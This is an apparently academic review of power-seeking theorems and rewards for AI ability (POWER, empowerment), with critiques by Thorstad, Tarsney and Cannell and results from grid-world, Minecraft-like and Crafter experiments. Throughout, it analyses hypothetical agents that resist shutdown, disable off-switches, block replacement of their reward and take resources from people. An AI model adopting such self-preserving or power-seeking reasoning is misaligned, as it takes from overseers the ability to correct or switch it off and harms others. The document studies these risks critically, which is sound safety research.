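| 6.6 | The options at one state contain a copy of those at another | For most goal distributions, the state with more options pays at least as much |
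| 6.9, part 1 | The options after one action contain a copy of those after another, and the agent cannot return after taking the action with fewer options | For most goal distributions, the action with more options leads to at least as much reward at the next step |
| 6.12 | At a discount rate of 1, the places where the agent can settle from one state contain a copy of those from another | For most goal distributions, the state with more places to settle pays at least as much, whatever the routes to them are like |

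In the eight-state environment with uniform rewards, the agent goes right, where it receives 0.67 per step, compared with 0.58 on the left and 0.50 after shutdown. It has no reason to prefer R1 to R2, or to stay in either, because both give the same reward.

Proposition 6.12 is about a discount rate of exactly 1, but POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at a rate of 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues do not extend their results on optimal actions, which concern the goals that make agents seek POWER, in the same way. They leave the connection between a rate of 1 and rates just below it to future work.

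### When the ranking holds outright

A result that holds for most goal distributions may not hold for the one a designer picks. Under Lemma B.3, it does hold if that distribution draws every state's reward independently from the same source. Permuting the states then leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and whatever holds for most of the orbit holds for that member. If the source is also continuous and bounded, and the state with more options has an extra one that is sometimes the single best, the agent's reward for ability is strictly higher in that state at any discount rate between 0 and 1.

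Uniform random rewards meet these conditions, but a small sample of goals drawn from them does not. A designer who measures ability with 30 random goals, the default number in the first AUP experiments, averages over only those goals, not the whole distribution. The sample's orbit is large, and the sample can be one of its atypical members. At a discount rate close to 1, a sample of five goals gives shutdown more POWER than R1 about 16% of the time. With 30 goals this happens less than 1% of the time, but L1 still gets more POWER than R1 in about 9% of samples, because L1's true POWER is closer to R1's than shutdown's is.

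The propositions also compare only two states at a time, as Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote. This matters for the 28 goals that each reward two states. If a distribution puts all its weight on one of these goals and the discount rate is close to 1, POWER is the best average reward the agent can get for that goal. L1 then has more POWER than shutdown for 11 goals and less for 6, and R1 has more than L1 for 11 goals and less for 9. But only 14 goals rank R1 first, L1 second and shutdown last, even if we allow ties. A designer who chooses a distribution that is not symmetric across states has to check the whole ranking.

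### A goal distribution that favours shutdown

If a distribution over goals puts all its weight on the goal that gives 1 point for every step in the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. The orbit of this distribution has eight members, one for each state, and under the other seven some other state has the most POWER. A designer could still choose the distribution that gives shutdown the most POWER.

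Shutdown can have more POWER than other places even when the weight on it is well below 100%. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the weight is on the shutdown goal and the rest is spread over uniform random goals. At a discount rate close to 1, the POWER of shutdown is $w + (1-w)/2$, and that of a place with $k$ final states to choose from is $(1-w)\,k/(k+1)$, provided the agent can no longer reach shutdown from there. Shutdown has more POWER than the right-hand rooms when $w$ exceeds 1/7. Once $w$ reaches 1/3, it has more POWER than any such place, however large $k$ is.

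In the eight-state environment, an agent with this reward would choose shutdown, because it can't wait at the start. The result would be different if it could wait beside the off-switch. Any state from which the agent can shut itself down in one step has at least as much POWER as shutdown, since the agent could always take that step. With any weight on the random goals, the state beside the switch has strictly more, because for some of those goals the agent would do better to stay there. The agent would therefore wait by the switch forever. Even with all the weight on shutdown, it would gain nothing by pressing the switch.

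### Holding options and spending them

The same thing happens with any goal, including one a designer wants the agent to carry out. Suppose the goal distribution contains only the parcel robot's delivery goal, which gives 1 point once. When the robot is one step from delivering the parcel, its POWER is $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. After delivery its POWER is zero, because there is nothing left to deliver. A robot rewarded for POWER would stop one step short of the door and stay there, receiving 0.01 at every step for being able to deliver the parcel.

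An agent with an ordinary goal may keep several options open for a while, if it needs to pass through a well-connected state, but it eventually gives them up to reach the state it values most. An agent rewarded at each step for its POWER has no such state to give up its options for. The junction shows how far the two agents can diverge as the number of exits grows, when rewards are independent and uniform and every exit leads to terminal states.

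| Exits | Share of ordinary goals for which waiting is optimal | POWER while waiting | POWER after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Adding exits makes an agent with an ordinary goal less likely to wait, because waiting is best only if the junction is a better place to stay than every other state. But for an agent rewarded for POWER, more exits make waiting more valuable. With nine exits and $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting forever is worth 91 points to this agent and leaving is worth 50.

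Agents maximising average reward and agents rewarded for POWER tend to make the same choice when they must commit at once. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, each leading to a separate set of states where it can settle, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising average reward tend to take the branch with the larger set, and that this branch also tends to have more POWER. They consider such choices fairly common in environments with irreversible actions. Avoiding shutdown is often a choice of this kind, so either kind of agent may resist shutdown.

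Once an agent with an ordinary goal has escaped shutdown and reached its best state, it can let its other options lapse. In these small environments nothing threatens that state, because the agent can stay there for good. If people could still remove the agent, its goal would give it a reason to keep enough control to prevent them, but no more. An agent rewarded for POWER, by contrast, receives less reward whenever it loses options, including ones it will never use.

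In the earlier shutdown calculation, one random goal in ten favoured shutdown over nine alternatives, so a designer might happen to pick a goal that favours shutdown. If the agent's goal is instead POWER averaged over those same random goals, the goals that favour shutdown count only as part of the average, and the average favours staying on.

### A detour that most goals would not take

POWER is an average of how well agents with ordinary goals can do, yet Proposition B.1 shows that an action leading to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal for those agents. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample, with uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the alternative leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

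A simple environment that produces these numbers has a waiting room and a corridor, and the agent can go to either from the start state. In the waiting room, it can stay or move to the corridor, which leads to two terminal states. The agent can therefore settle in any of three places from the waiting room, so its POWER there is 3/4. From the corridor it can settle in only two, so its POWER there is 2/3.

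The waiting room is the best of the three places for a third of all goals. For the other two-thirds, it delays the agent's arrival at a terminal state by one step. The loss from that delay approaches zero as the discount rate approaches 1, but an agent will still avoid the waiting room if going there is even slightly worse. POWER depends on the size of gains and losses as well as their frequency, so a large gain for a third of the goals outweighs a negligible loss for the rest.

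Turner and colleagues describe the contrast as between an average and something like a median. They also prove a version for orbits, in which an action leads to more POWER for most goal distributions but is not optimal for most of them.

An agent rewarded for POWER goes to the waiting room, an option that an agent would reject under two-thirds of goals. It stays there rather than continuing to the corridor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, staying earns it about 75 points, compared with about 50 for going through the corridor to a terminal state.

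### How quickly POWER can rise and fall

An agent might try to increase its income in sudden leaps or in small steps, and Proposition 5.5 limits one kind of leap. Let rewards lie between $b$ and $c$. If the agent can get from $s$ to $s'$ in one step and back in one step, both with certainty, then

$$\left|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right| \leq (c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

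With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, one reversible step changes POWER by at most 0.01.

It would be natural to conclude that a large, quick gain in POWER must come from something that is hard to undo. The proof rules this out, because it relies on a lemma that also limits irreversible gains. For any action the agent could take in state $s$, the lemma implies that

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \geq (1-\gamma)\,b + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right]$$

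where $s'$ is the next state. If the action led to a much better position, being able to take that action would already have given the agent most of the benefit. With rewards between 0 and 1, no action can multiply expected POWER by more than $1/\gamma$, or raise it by more than $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ an agent needs at least 41 steps to get from 0.50 to 0.75. At a discount rate of 1 its expected POWER can never rise.

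Only losses of POWER can be both large and quick. An agent at the junction loses 0.41 in a single step when it takes one of the nine exits. The inequality limits a loss to at most $1-\gamma^n$ if the agent can undo the change with certainty in $n$ steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that loses 0.1 in one step needs at least 11 steps to be certain of undoing the change, if it can undo it at all.

Gains can look larger for two other reasons. The limit applies to averages, so an agent that enters a lottery with a one-in-a-hundred chance of great power gains little by entering, but a lot if it wins. The limit also assumes optimal values, so an estimate based on learned skills can jump when the agent discovers a use for something, because the earlier estimate was too low.

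At high discount rates, an agent rewarded for POWER is therefore mostly protecting what it could already do. For example, disabling its off-switch barely raises its POWER from the moment before, because it was already able to disable the switch, whereas accepting shutdown would greatly reduce its POWER. A reward only for gains in POWER would give the agent almost nothing for disabling the switch, but a reward at each step for its level of POWER gives it a strong reason to do so.

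Such an agent can still have a reason to gather resources if others might take them. If a key will always hang on the same hook, an agent with a discount rate of 1 already counts everything the key could open, so it can leave the key there. But if somebody else might take the key, the agent has a reason to take it first, because it would probably lose POWER by leaving it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents with ordinary goals tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they say they don't yet know formally when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

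The designer can also choose different discount rates for POWER and for the agent's income. The rate used in POWER controls how much things the agent has not yet reached count towards it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's present POWER can be at most 5% lower than that of a position five steps away if this rate is 0.99, and at most 41% lower if it is 0.9. A short horizon in POWER therefore allows a stronger incentive to acquire things, especially if the agent looks far ahead when adding up its income.

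### The ceiling

By Proposition 5.4, POWER is at most the average of the highest reward among all the states. The junction reaches this limit, which is 10/11 for ten states with independent uniform rewards. With 1,000 states, the limit is 0.999. An agent with a POWER of 0.91 in the larger environment has at most 0.09 left to gain.

That remainder is small for a single step, but an agent rewarded for its POWER at every step can collect it each time. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the total can reach 9 points, so the agent still has a reason to seek it unless something else in the reward outweighs those points.

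The ceiling also gives little protection against extreme outcomes. A Markov decision process specifies in advance every state the agent could bring about. If one of those states is a world in which the agent controls every factory and power station, the calculation of the ceiling already includes it. Getting close to the ceiling may therefore require a great deal of control. An agent at the ceiling has no reason to gain more, but it still loses reward if its POWER falls, so it has a reason to defend its position.

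### The next step and the whole future

Power-seeking, as Turner and colleagues define it, depends only on the next state. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of its POWER may not choose the most power-seeking action, because a state can offer many options without allowing the agent to keep them.

Suppose the agent has to choose between a crossing and a junction. From the crossing, it must move on after one step to one of ten terminal states. At the junction, it can wait or move on to one of three. With independent uniform rewards, the crossing has a POWER of 0.91 and the junction 0.80, so going to the crossing is the more power-seeking action. But if the agent is rewarded for POWER itself, it receives 0.91 only once at the crossing, then 0.50 per step in a terminal state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted reward is about 50 for going to the crossing and 80 for waiting at the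 junction.

An agent may also do the reverse and accept less POWER for a while to have more later. Suppose it can go either to a junction with five exits or into a one-way corridor that leads, after 20 steps, to a junction with nine exits. POWER is 0.86 at the five-exit junction and 0.83 at the start of the corridor, so an agent that looked only at the next state would choose the junction. Over the whole future, however, waiting at the five-exit junction is worth 86 points, while taking the corridor and then waiting at the nine-exit junction is worth 90.

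An agent with an ordinary goal loses nothing by being unable to wait at the crossing. If it is far-sighted, it cares about which of the 14 possible final states is best, and ten of them lie beyond the crossing. About 71% of random goals would therefore lead it to the crossing. Going there is also the more power-seeking action under Turner and his co-authors' definition. An agent whose reward is POWER itself would instead go to the junction and wait.

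## Which objections to the theorems still apply, and the case for rewarding ability

Philosophers have criticised the power-seeking theorems mainly as evidence about agents whose goals are not yet known. Some of these criticisms no longer apply when the designer has made ability the goal. The critics wrote about agents with ordinary goals, so the applications to repertoire rewards below, and most of the worked figures, are inferences from the definitions.

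### Finding power useful and pursuing it

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates three claims. Goal Realization holds that power would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad thinks the theorems give it little support. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

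An agent that maximises a repertoire reward has a reason to seek power even if power is useful for nothing else, so for this agent the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is no longer in doubt. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is still in doubt, because how much power the agent seeks depends on the measure of ability, on what its surroundings offer and on anything else in the reward. At the junction with nine exits, for example, it gets a POWER of 0.91 at every step by standing still.

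Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. Turner and colleagues count how many rearrangements of a goal favour an action, but an agent acts on the goal it has. The count matters only if designers could easily have produced one of the other goals by mistake. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values favour something other than helping, but this gives no reason to expect that a fairly decent person won't help her.

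A repertoire reward doesn't depend on such a count, because the designer rewards ability on purpose. Thorstad expects designers to use their judgement to steer agents away from harmful goals, but here they have used it to reward power.

His objection about morality also applies less strongly. He points out that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so nobody should assume that a superintelligent agent would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. But it might understand this and still not care. If an agent is rewarded only for ability, any moral motivation has to come from somewhere else. A language model might have picked some up from human writing, but an agent trained from scratch in a game world has had no such source.

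### Counting sheep

Thorstad's Dreamland Problem changes Turner and colleagues' eight-state environment by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave the network. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it.

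Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. A sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, but then we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would avoid shutdown either. If the agent would enter Dreamland instead, designers have an easy way to keep it harmless.

With POWER as the reward, the agent's behaviour depends on the goal distribution. If every state has an independent uniform reward and the agent can also stay where it is, three sheep-counting states have a POWER of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the right-hand rooms, so the agent enters Dreamland. If all the Dreamland states share a single reward, their POWER is 0.50, the same as after shutdown, and the agent stays out. Empowerment counts the states separately even then, as long as the agent can distinguish them.

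This would be a fragile safety measure. An agent that could wait at the entrance and discounted the future very little would stay there, just as it would stay beside an off-switch. A real machine running Dreamland would also need electricity, so an agent that understood this would have a reason to protect the power supply.

### Which kind of ability

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of what Thorstad criticises. He drops the assumption that agents maximise discounted rewards. His agents instead maximise expected utility as they move through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

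Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must favour no outcome over another, rule out no utility function in advance, and give zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally. Such an agent is more likely to take one choice than another if the first offers every lottery the second does and some extra ones. If the first choice also widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney argues that, with some idealisation, survival and free information fit the first description, and all-purpose resources such as money fit the second. He concedes that real choices rarely fit either, because most actions rule out something that another action would have allowed.

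Agents with different goals may also want different kinds of power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a four-outcome version of his example, an agent can either veto one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or favour one, giving it a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

| Measure | Veto one outcome | Favour one outcome |
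|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average over an equal mix of both kinds of goal | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

An agent that is easy to please wants a veto, the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to get the best. If an agent is rewarded for its average ability across goals, the designer's distribution of goals determines which power earns more reward. The two powers tie if the goals are an equal mix of both kinds, and a few more goals of either kind would break the tie. Empowerment ranks the veto higher whatever the goals are. So a designer who rewards ability in general still chooses which kind of ability counts, perhaps without noticing.

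Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is useful for almost every goal, so he expects that most agents with a good chance of getting it will be tempted to try, unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal. If future AI agents live in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can get close to absolute power, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. This is less reassuring if an agent is rewarded for ability, because it then has a reason to make any gain that its reward measures, even one that leaves it far from absolute power.

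He also notes that one agent can have power without another having less. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order. An agent rewarded for ability could do well among such friends, but it would lose reward if they began to refuse anchovies, even if it never meant to order any. An agent with an ordinary goal would be worse off only if it wanted anchovies.

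### Optimal agents in finite worlds

Other objections apply whatever the reward is. The theorems describe agents that choose optimally in worlds with finitely many states, and Turner and colleagues' propositions apply only if one state's options contain a copy of another's. Nobody could check that condition for a real building, let alone for the internet. Thorstad calls a related difficulty the wise fool problem. In arguments for catastrophe, agents are assumed to be clever enough to overcome humanity, but their minds are modelled with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate even for people.

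The problem with the winning lottery ticket also applies to empowerment. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, observes that some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. An idealised measure of empowerment counts that money as already ours, but a realistic one leaves it out, so an agent rewarded by the realistic measure would gain a great deal by stealing the password.

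### Whether a trained agent wants its reward

Thorstad distinguishes what training rewards an agent for from the internal goal, if any, that the trained agent pursues. Since proving the theorems, Turner has also argued that reward shapes a trained policy without necessarily becoming its goal. He and Tadepalli conjectured in 2022 that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, and that most rewards would still produce policies that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that the conjecture goes well beyond their formal results and needs its own argument.

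An agent trained on a reward for ability might therefore come to want the things that gave it ability during training, such as keys, tools and open ground, rather than ability itself. It could then keep collecting keys in a place without locks and ignore a source of power it never encountered in training, such as a bank account.

This doesn't make the reward safe. Training on ability reinforces gathering resources whenever that raises the agent's measured ability, while training on a task reinforces it only when it helps with the task. An agent trained on ability therefore seems more likely to form a habit of gathering resources, whatever it ends up wanting. The agent also may not learn the limits in its reward. POWER has a ceiling, but an agent that has learned to want keys won't necessarily stop collecting them when its POWER levels off.

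The argument doesn't apply to agents that calculate the measure and use it to choose actions. Turner and colleagues' planning agents calculate the AUP penalty before each move. In Cannell's proposed design, a planner predicts future states, estimates empowerment in each and picks the best plan. Such an agent is built to aim at its measure of ability, including any errors in the estimate.

### Seeking power for its own sake

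The usual explanation of power-seeking is that power helps an agent get something else. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can also come directly from a drive to keep control and reduce uncertainty. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI is a version that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through all possible futures.

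Hayashi and Takahashi give Self-AIXI a penalty for the gap between its current policy and the optimal one. They then show that the same gap appears in a formula for variational empowerment, an estimate of empowerment that is never higher than the true value:

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \text{gap between current and optimal policy}$$

The gap shrinks as the agent learns, which raises the estimate. They conclude that an agent that improves its policy this way ends up maximising empowerment. The argument assumes that the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can approximate empowerment tractably. They report no experiments.

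Their conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. When the gap reaches zero, the estimate equals the agent's true empowerment, but that can be low. A prisoner could learn exactly how little control a locked cell allows without gaining any control. Their own convergence result also implies that the agent ends up earning as much reward as AIXI, which has no separate drive for control.

The distinction between the two motives is still useful. With a repertoire reward, the drive does not have to be derived, because the designer has put it in. Hayashi and Takahashi describe two regions that offer the same short-term reward, but one allows more control. An agent that cares only about external reward might be indifferent between them, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more control. A far-sighted agent with an ordinary goal might make the same choice, but only if it expected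 to use the control later.

### Do extra options matter less and less?

One argument for repertoire rewards is that an agent with many options gains little from a few more. This should make it cautious, since a risky grab for power could lose it everything it has. Thorstad mentions bounded utilities and risk aversion as familiar ways to make an agent less willing to sacrifice one thing for another, and POWER is bounded by definition.

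Suppose an agent can choose among a few lasting outcomes, and a gamble would either raise that number to 1,000 or lead to permanent shutdown. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, the table shows how likely success must be before the gamble is worth taking.

| Outcomes available now | Agent rewarded for POWER | Agent rewarded for empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
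| 10 | 82% | 33% |
| 100 | 98% | 67% |

The argument is strong for POWER. An agent rewarded for POWER that has ten options would refuse a gamble with a 70% chance of success, while an agent rewarded for empowerment would accept it. The same caution gives the first agent a reason to remove even small threats to what it already has, and doesn't stop it from pursuing gains that carry no risk.

The caution also depends on the goals. Suppose the world contains 100 switches, each goal gives an independent uniform reward to each position of each switch, and the agent's total reward is the average over all the switches. Taking control of a switch raises the expected reward from that switch from 1/2 to 2/3, which adds 1/600 to the agent's POWER however many switches it already controls. Empowerment also rises by one bit per switch. Returns diminish when new options compete with old ones to be the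 single best, but not when the agent adds control over separate parts of the world.

### A small stake in each goal

Tarsney notes that many writers on instrumental convergence expect agents to protect their final goals. For example, a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips would resist being changed to minimise it. By contrast, if an agent is rewarded for its ability across 100 equally weighted goals, only a hundredth of its reward depends on each goal, so it might seem easier to correct.

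The answer depends on the correction. Suppose the agent is waiting at the nine-exit junction with $\gamma = 0.99$ and judges each change by its present reward.

| What people do | What the agent does next | Total by its present reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name a new goal, but leave the ability reward as it is | Keeps waiting | 91 |
| Switch the agent off | Nothing | 50 |
| Replace the ability reward with a random ordinary goal | Leaves the junction in nine cases out of ten | 54 |
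| Replace it with a repertoire reward that also favours waiting | Keeps waiting | 91 |

The agent accepts a new goal but doesn't carry it out, because leaving would use up its options. To make it act, people would have to make the new goal outweigh the ability reward, or replace that reward. If the agent foresaw that an ordinary goal would replace the reward, preventing this would be worth about 37 points to it, nearly as much as the 41 points for avoiding shutdown. The agent's willingness to take on any goal is therefore little evidence that it would accept being switched off or losing its ability reward.

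Turner's delayed-goal game avoids this conflict because the agent's reward includes what it will earn by pursuing the goal it receives. An agent rewarded only for POWER is rewarded for preparing to pursue a goal but not for pursuing one.

An agent with a small stake in each goal will also sacrifice any one of them for a small gain elsewhere. Thorstad discusses a 2015 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent divides resources among regions of the universe and adds up how much it values the state of each. If the state of a region can change the agent's utility by at most $c$, the agent will take that region's resources whenever doing so lets it gain more than $c$ elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and replies that designers could give a large weight to the region where people live.

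But a reward spread evenly over 100 goals gives each one little weight. If one of the goals is a clean river, and ability for each goal lies between 0 and 1, making the river impossible to clean lowers the agent's average ability by at most 0.01. Any larger gain in the average from the other goals would outweigh that loss.

### Cannell's case for empowerment

Cannell uses instrumental convergence to argue for rewarding ability. If agents with almost any long-term goal do best by first gaining empowerment, then empowerment can stand in for goals that nobody knows how to write down. He thinks much of what people value, including knowledge, status and fun, derives from empowerment, with sex and reproduction as the main exception.

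However, he wants to reward an AI for people's empowerment, not its own. He describes an AI that seeks only its own empowerment as the dangerous kind, which neither loves nor hates us but "simply does not care". In his design, it differs from the altruistic kind only in whose future states the planner evaluates. He expects both kinds to seek power for themselves at first, so people could not easily tell them apart by their words and actions. He also thinks the altruistic kind would probably need some reward for its own empowerment early in training.

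His argument therefore supports rewarding an agent for its own ability only as a way to get learning started. The claim that empowerment can stand in for other goals matters for both kinds of AI. Cannell says that the best plans for almost all reasonable goals converge over long horizons, which makes empowerment an unusually robust target. But the plans converge only as far as the junction, where most ordinary goals require the agent to leave and POWER rewards it for waiting. In Tarsney's choice between vetoing an outcome and favouring one, the two kinds of agent disagree even earlier, and they would still disagree however many uneventful steps came before the choice.

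One reader of Cannell's post, crediting Charlie Steiner with a similar point, objected that an AI trying to empower people would want them to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that planning for the long term favours saving. He suggested giving the AI the same discount rate as people, or having it learn their short-term values directly and using empowerment only for the long term.

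The parcel robot would still stop one step short of the door if the discount rate were changed, but adding a value for the delivery itself can solve this. At $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting for ever earns 1 point in total, so the robot will deliver the parcel if delivery is worth more than that. The added value then determines when the robot uses its ability, so somebody has to set it correctly.

The same reader asked how the formula would distinguish between two plans. In one, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to want more power, so that they gather more resources for themselves from then on. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could produce wealth more effectively than any brainwashed human. That may be true, but it only makes brainwashing inefficient, and the formula would still score the two plans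 equally if they led to the same empowerment.

Cannell also argues that corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it, is useful only if the agent starts with the wrong utility function. He sees no need for corrigibility if human empowerment is a good enough goal. By contrast, AUP is based on the expectation that the first reward people write will be wrong.

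## What agents rewarded for ability do in experiments

Researchers first tested rewards for ability in small simulated worlds, where a program can calculate empowerment almost exactly and the agent has nothing to learn. In later experiments, they trained neural networks in worlds too large for that calculation, so the agent's reward depended on an estimate that could be wrong.

### Staircases, bridges and lava

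Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. On each turn it could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. For every possible action, the program used a perfect model of the world to simulate 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from the resulting state, and counted the different places where the agent ended up. The logarithm of this count approximates the agent's empowerment. The agent then took the action with the highest count.

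Salge and colleagues gave this reward to three kinds of agent, each starting on solid earth. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug out earth and built staircases with it. A flying agent tunnelled down through the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could not climb usually stayed on the surface, because it could not have got out of a hole. It kept a high score without digging, because the places it could have reached by digging still counted towards its ability.

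Salge and colleagues also estimated how much a different body could have done in the same position. The climber and the flyer each shaped a world that suited its own body better than the other's. At some points the climber's building helped a flyer too, but the climber was not rewarded for this. Although the two agents were never in the world together, this is an early measurement of how one agent's gain in ability can fail to help another agent, or even make it less able.

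In another test, a stream of lava divided the world, and touching it killed the agent. Within 50 turns, the agent had typically laid a block over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It had no goal of crossing and looked only one step ahead when choosing an action. Picking up the block and placing it over the lava each increased the number of places the agent could reach.

When lava spread across the world from one corner, most agents built a small island and stood on it. Others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials. The agents underground could reach more places than those on islands, so the most common solution was not the best by the agent's own measure. Early in each trial, the available actions all led to counts of between 55 and 65 reachable places, so random variation in the samples could determine the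 agent's first moves and therefore its later strategy.

The sampling also limited which losses an agent would notice. If one random sequence in a thousand reaches a certain place, 1,000 samples will include one that reaches it only about 63% of the time. An agent might therefore do nothing to protect its access to places that are hard to reach.

Salge and colleagues expected that an agent given a large penalty for touching lava would also learn to avoid it, but would not excavate caves or build bridges to islands. They did not test this by training such an agent.

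### Centres, doorways and a key

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues calculated potential empowerment for every state of several small grids. On an empty 5-by-5 grid, it was highest in the middle, and the agent went there. In the grid with the key, being in the middle was not enough to maximise it, and the agent fetched the key first.

The doorway between two rooms stood out for its high empowerment only when the measure covered enough future steps. At a discount rate of 0.5, which gives a horizon of a step or two, the middle of each room also had high empowerment.

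One of their theorems explains why. Suppose an agent repeatedly tries to reach some future state from the same starting point. It can draw a new skill at random for each attempt or use one skill throughout. In a world with finitely many states, potential empowerment is the average logarithm of the factor by which using one skill throughout reduces the expected number of attempts, for the best available set of skills.

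In a simple example, each room is a single state, and from the doorway one of two skills always leads to the left room and the other always leads to the right. An agent that picks a skill at random needs two attempts on average to end in the left room, while one that commits to the correct skill needs one. The doorway therefore offers $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Deep inside the left room, both skills might end there within the horizon, so committing to one would save no attempts.

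### How two policies learn from each other

For larger worlds, Ji and colleagues developed a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which they describe in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. It trains a set of skills together with a position-seeking policy, which looks for good places to start them:

1. The position-seeking policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps.
2. The program records the agent's state and draws a skill at random. The skill policy carries out that skill until the episode ends.
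3. A classifier compares the recorded state with later ones and learns to identify the skill that produced the change. The skill policy earns more reward when its skill is easier to identify.
4. To estimate the empowerment of a state, the program draws eight skills and averages the reward it expects each to earn from there. This average becomes the position-seeking policy's reward in that state.

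Suppose the agent has only eight skills. In the middle of a room, the classifier can distinguish all eight, which gives an estimate of 3 bits. In a corner, the walls might make each skill end in the same place as one other. The classifier would then give the correct skill a probability of 1/2, and the estimate would fall to $\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/8} = 2$ bits. The position-seeking policy would learn to leave the corner, and the skill policy would get more practice in the middle.

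Ji and colleagues also trained a version that did not switch policies within an episode and began every episode from the usual starting point. Its skills worked from there, but its position-seeking policy did not reliably find good positions. A likely reason is that the skills had little practice in the places they were supposed to evaluate.

### What the agents learned

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in four settings, with five training runs in each.

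| Setting | What counts towards ability | Steps per run | What the position-seeking policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot in an arena with a ball | All 42 features of the robot and ball | 500 million | Walks to the middle and stays there | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer, the same robot and arena | The ball's position | 500 million | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
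| BuilderBench, a gripper and three cubes | The cubes' positions | 100 million | Moves behind the cubes and stays there | Knock them in different directions |
| Crafter, the survival game | The agent's inventory | 1 or 2 billion | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two earlier methods for maximising empowerment in every setting except Crafter. The earlier methods measure control through fixed sequences of actions, whereas SEE's skills can react to what happens. In Ant, the robots trained by the earlier methods barely moved. In AntSoccer, one of these methods sometimes brought the robot to the ball, but the robot then kicked the ball into a corner, where it could do less with it. Neither earlier method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues rebuilt both, and better implementations might perform better.

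Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. The SEE agents unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode without any reward for doing so. The best earlier result for agents with only an exploration reward was about 5.5. In one episode, the position-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy.

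The comparison with the earlier result may not be quite fair. Ji and colleagues write that both figures come from 1 billion training steps, but their table of settings lists 2 billion steps per run. The table also lists 0.9 extra simulated steps for each counted step, used only to train the classifier. If the table is right, each run used about 3.8 billion simulated steps, and some of SEE's advantage could come from the additional data.

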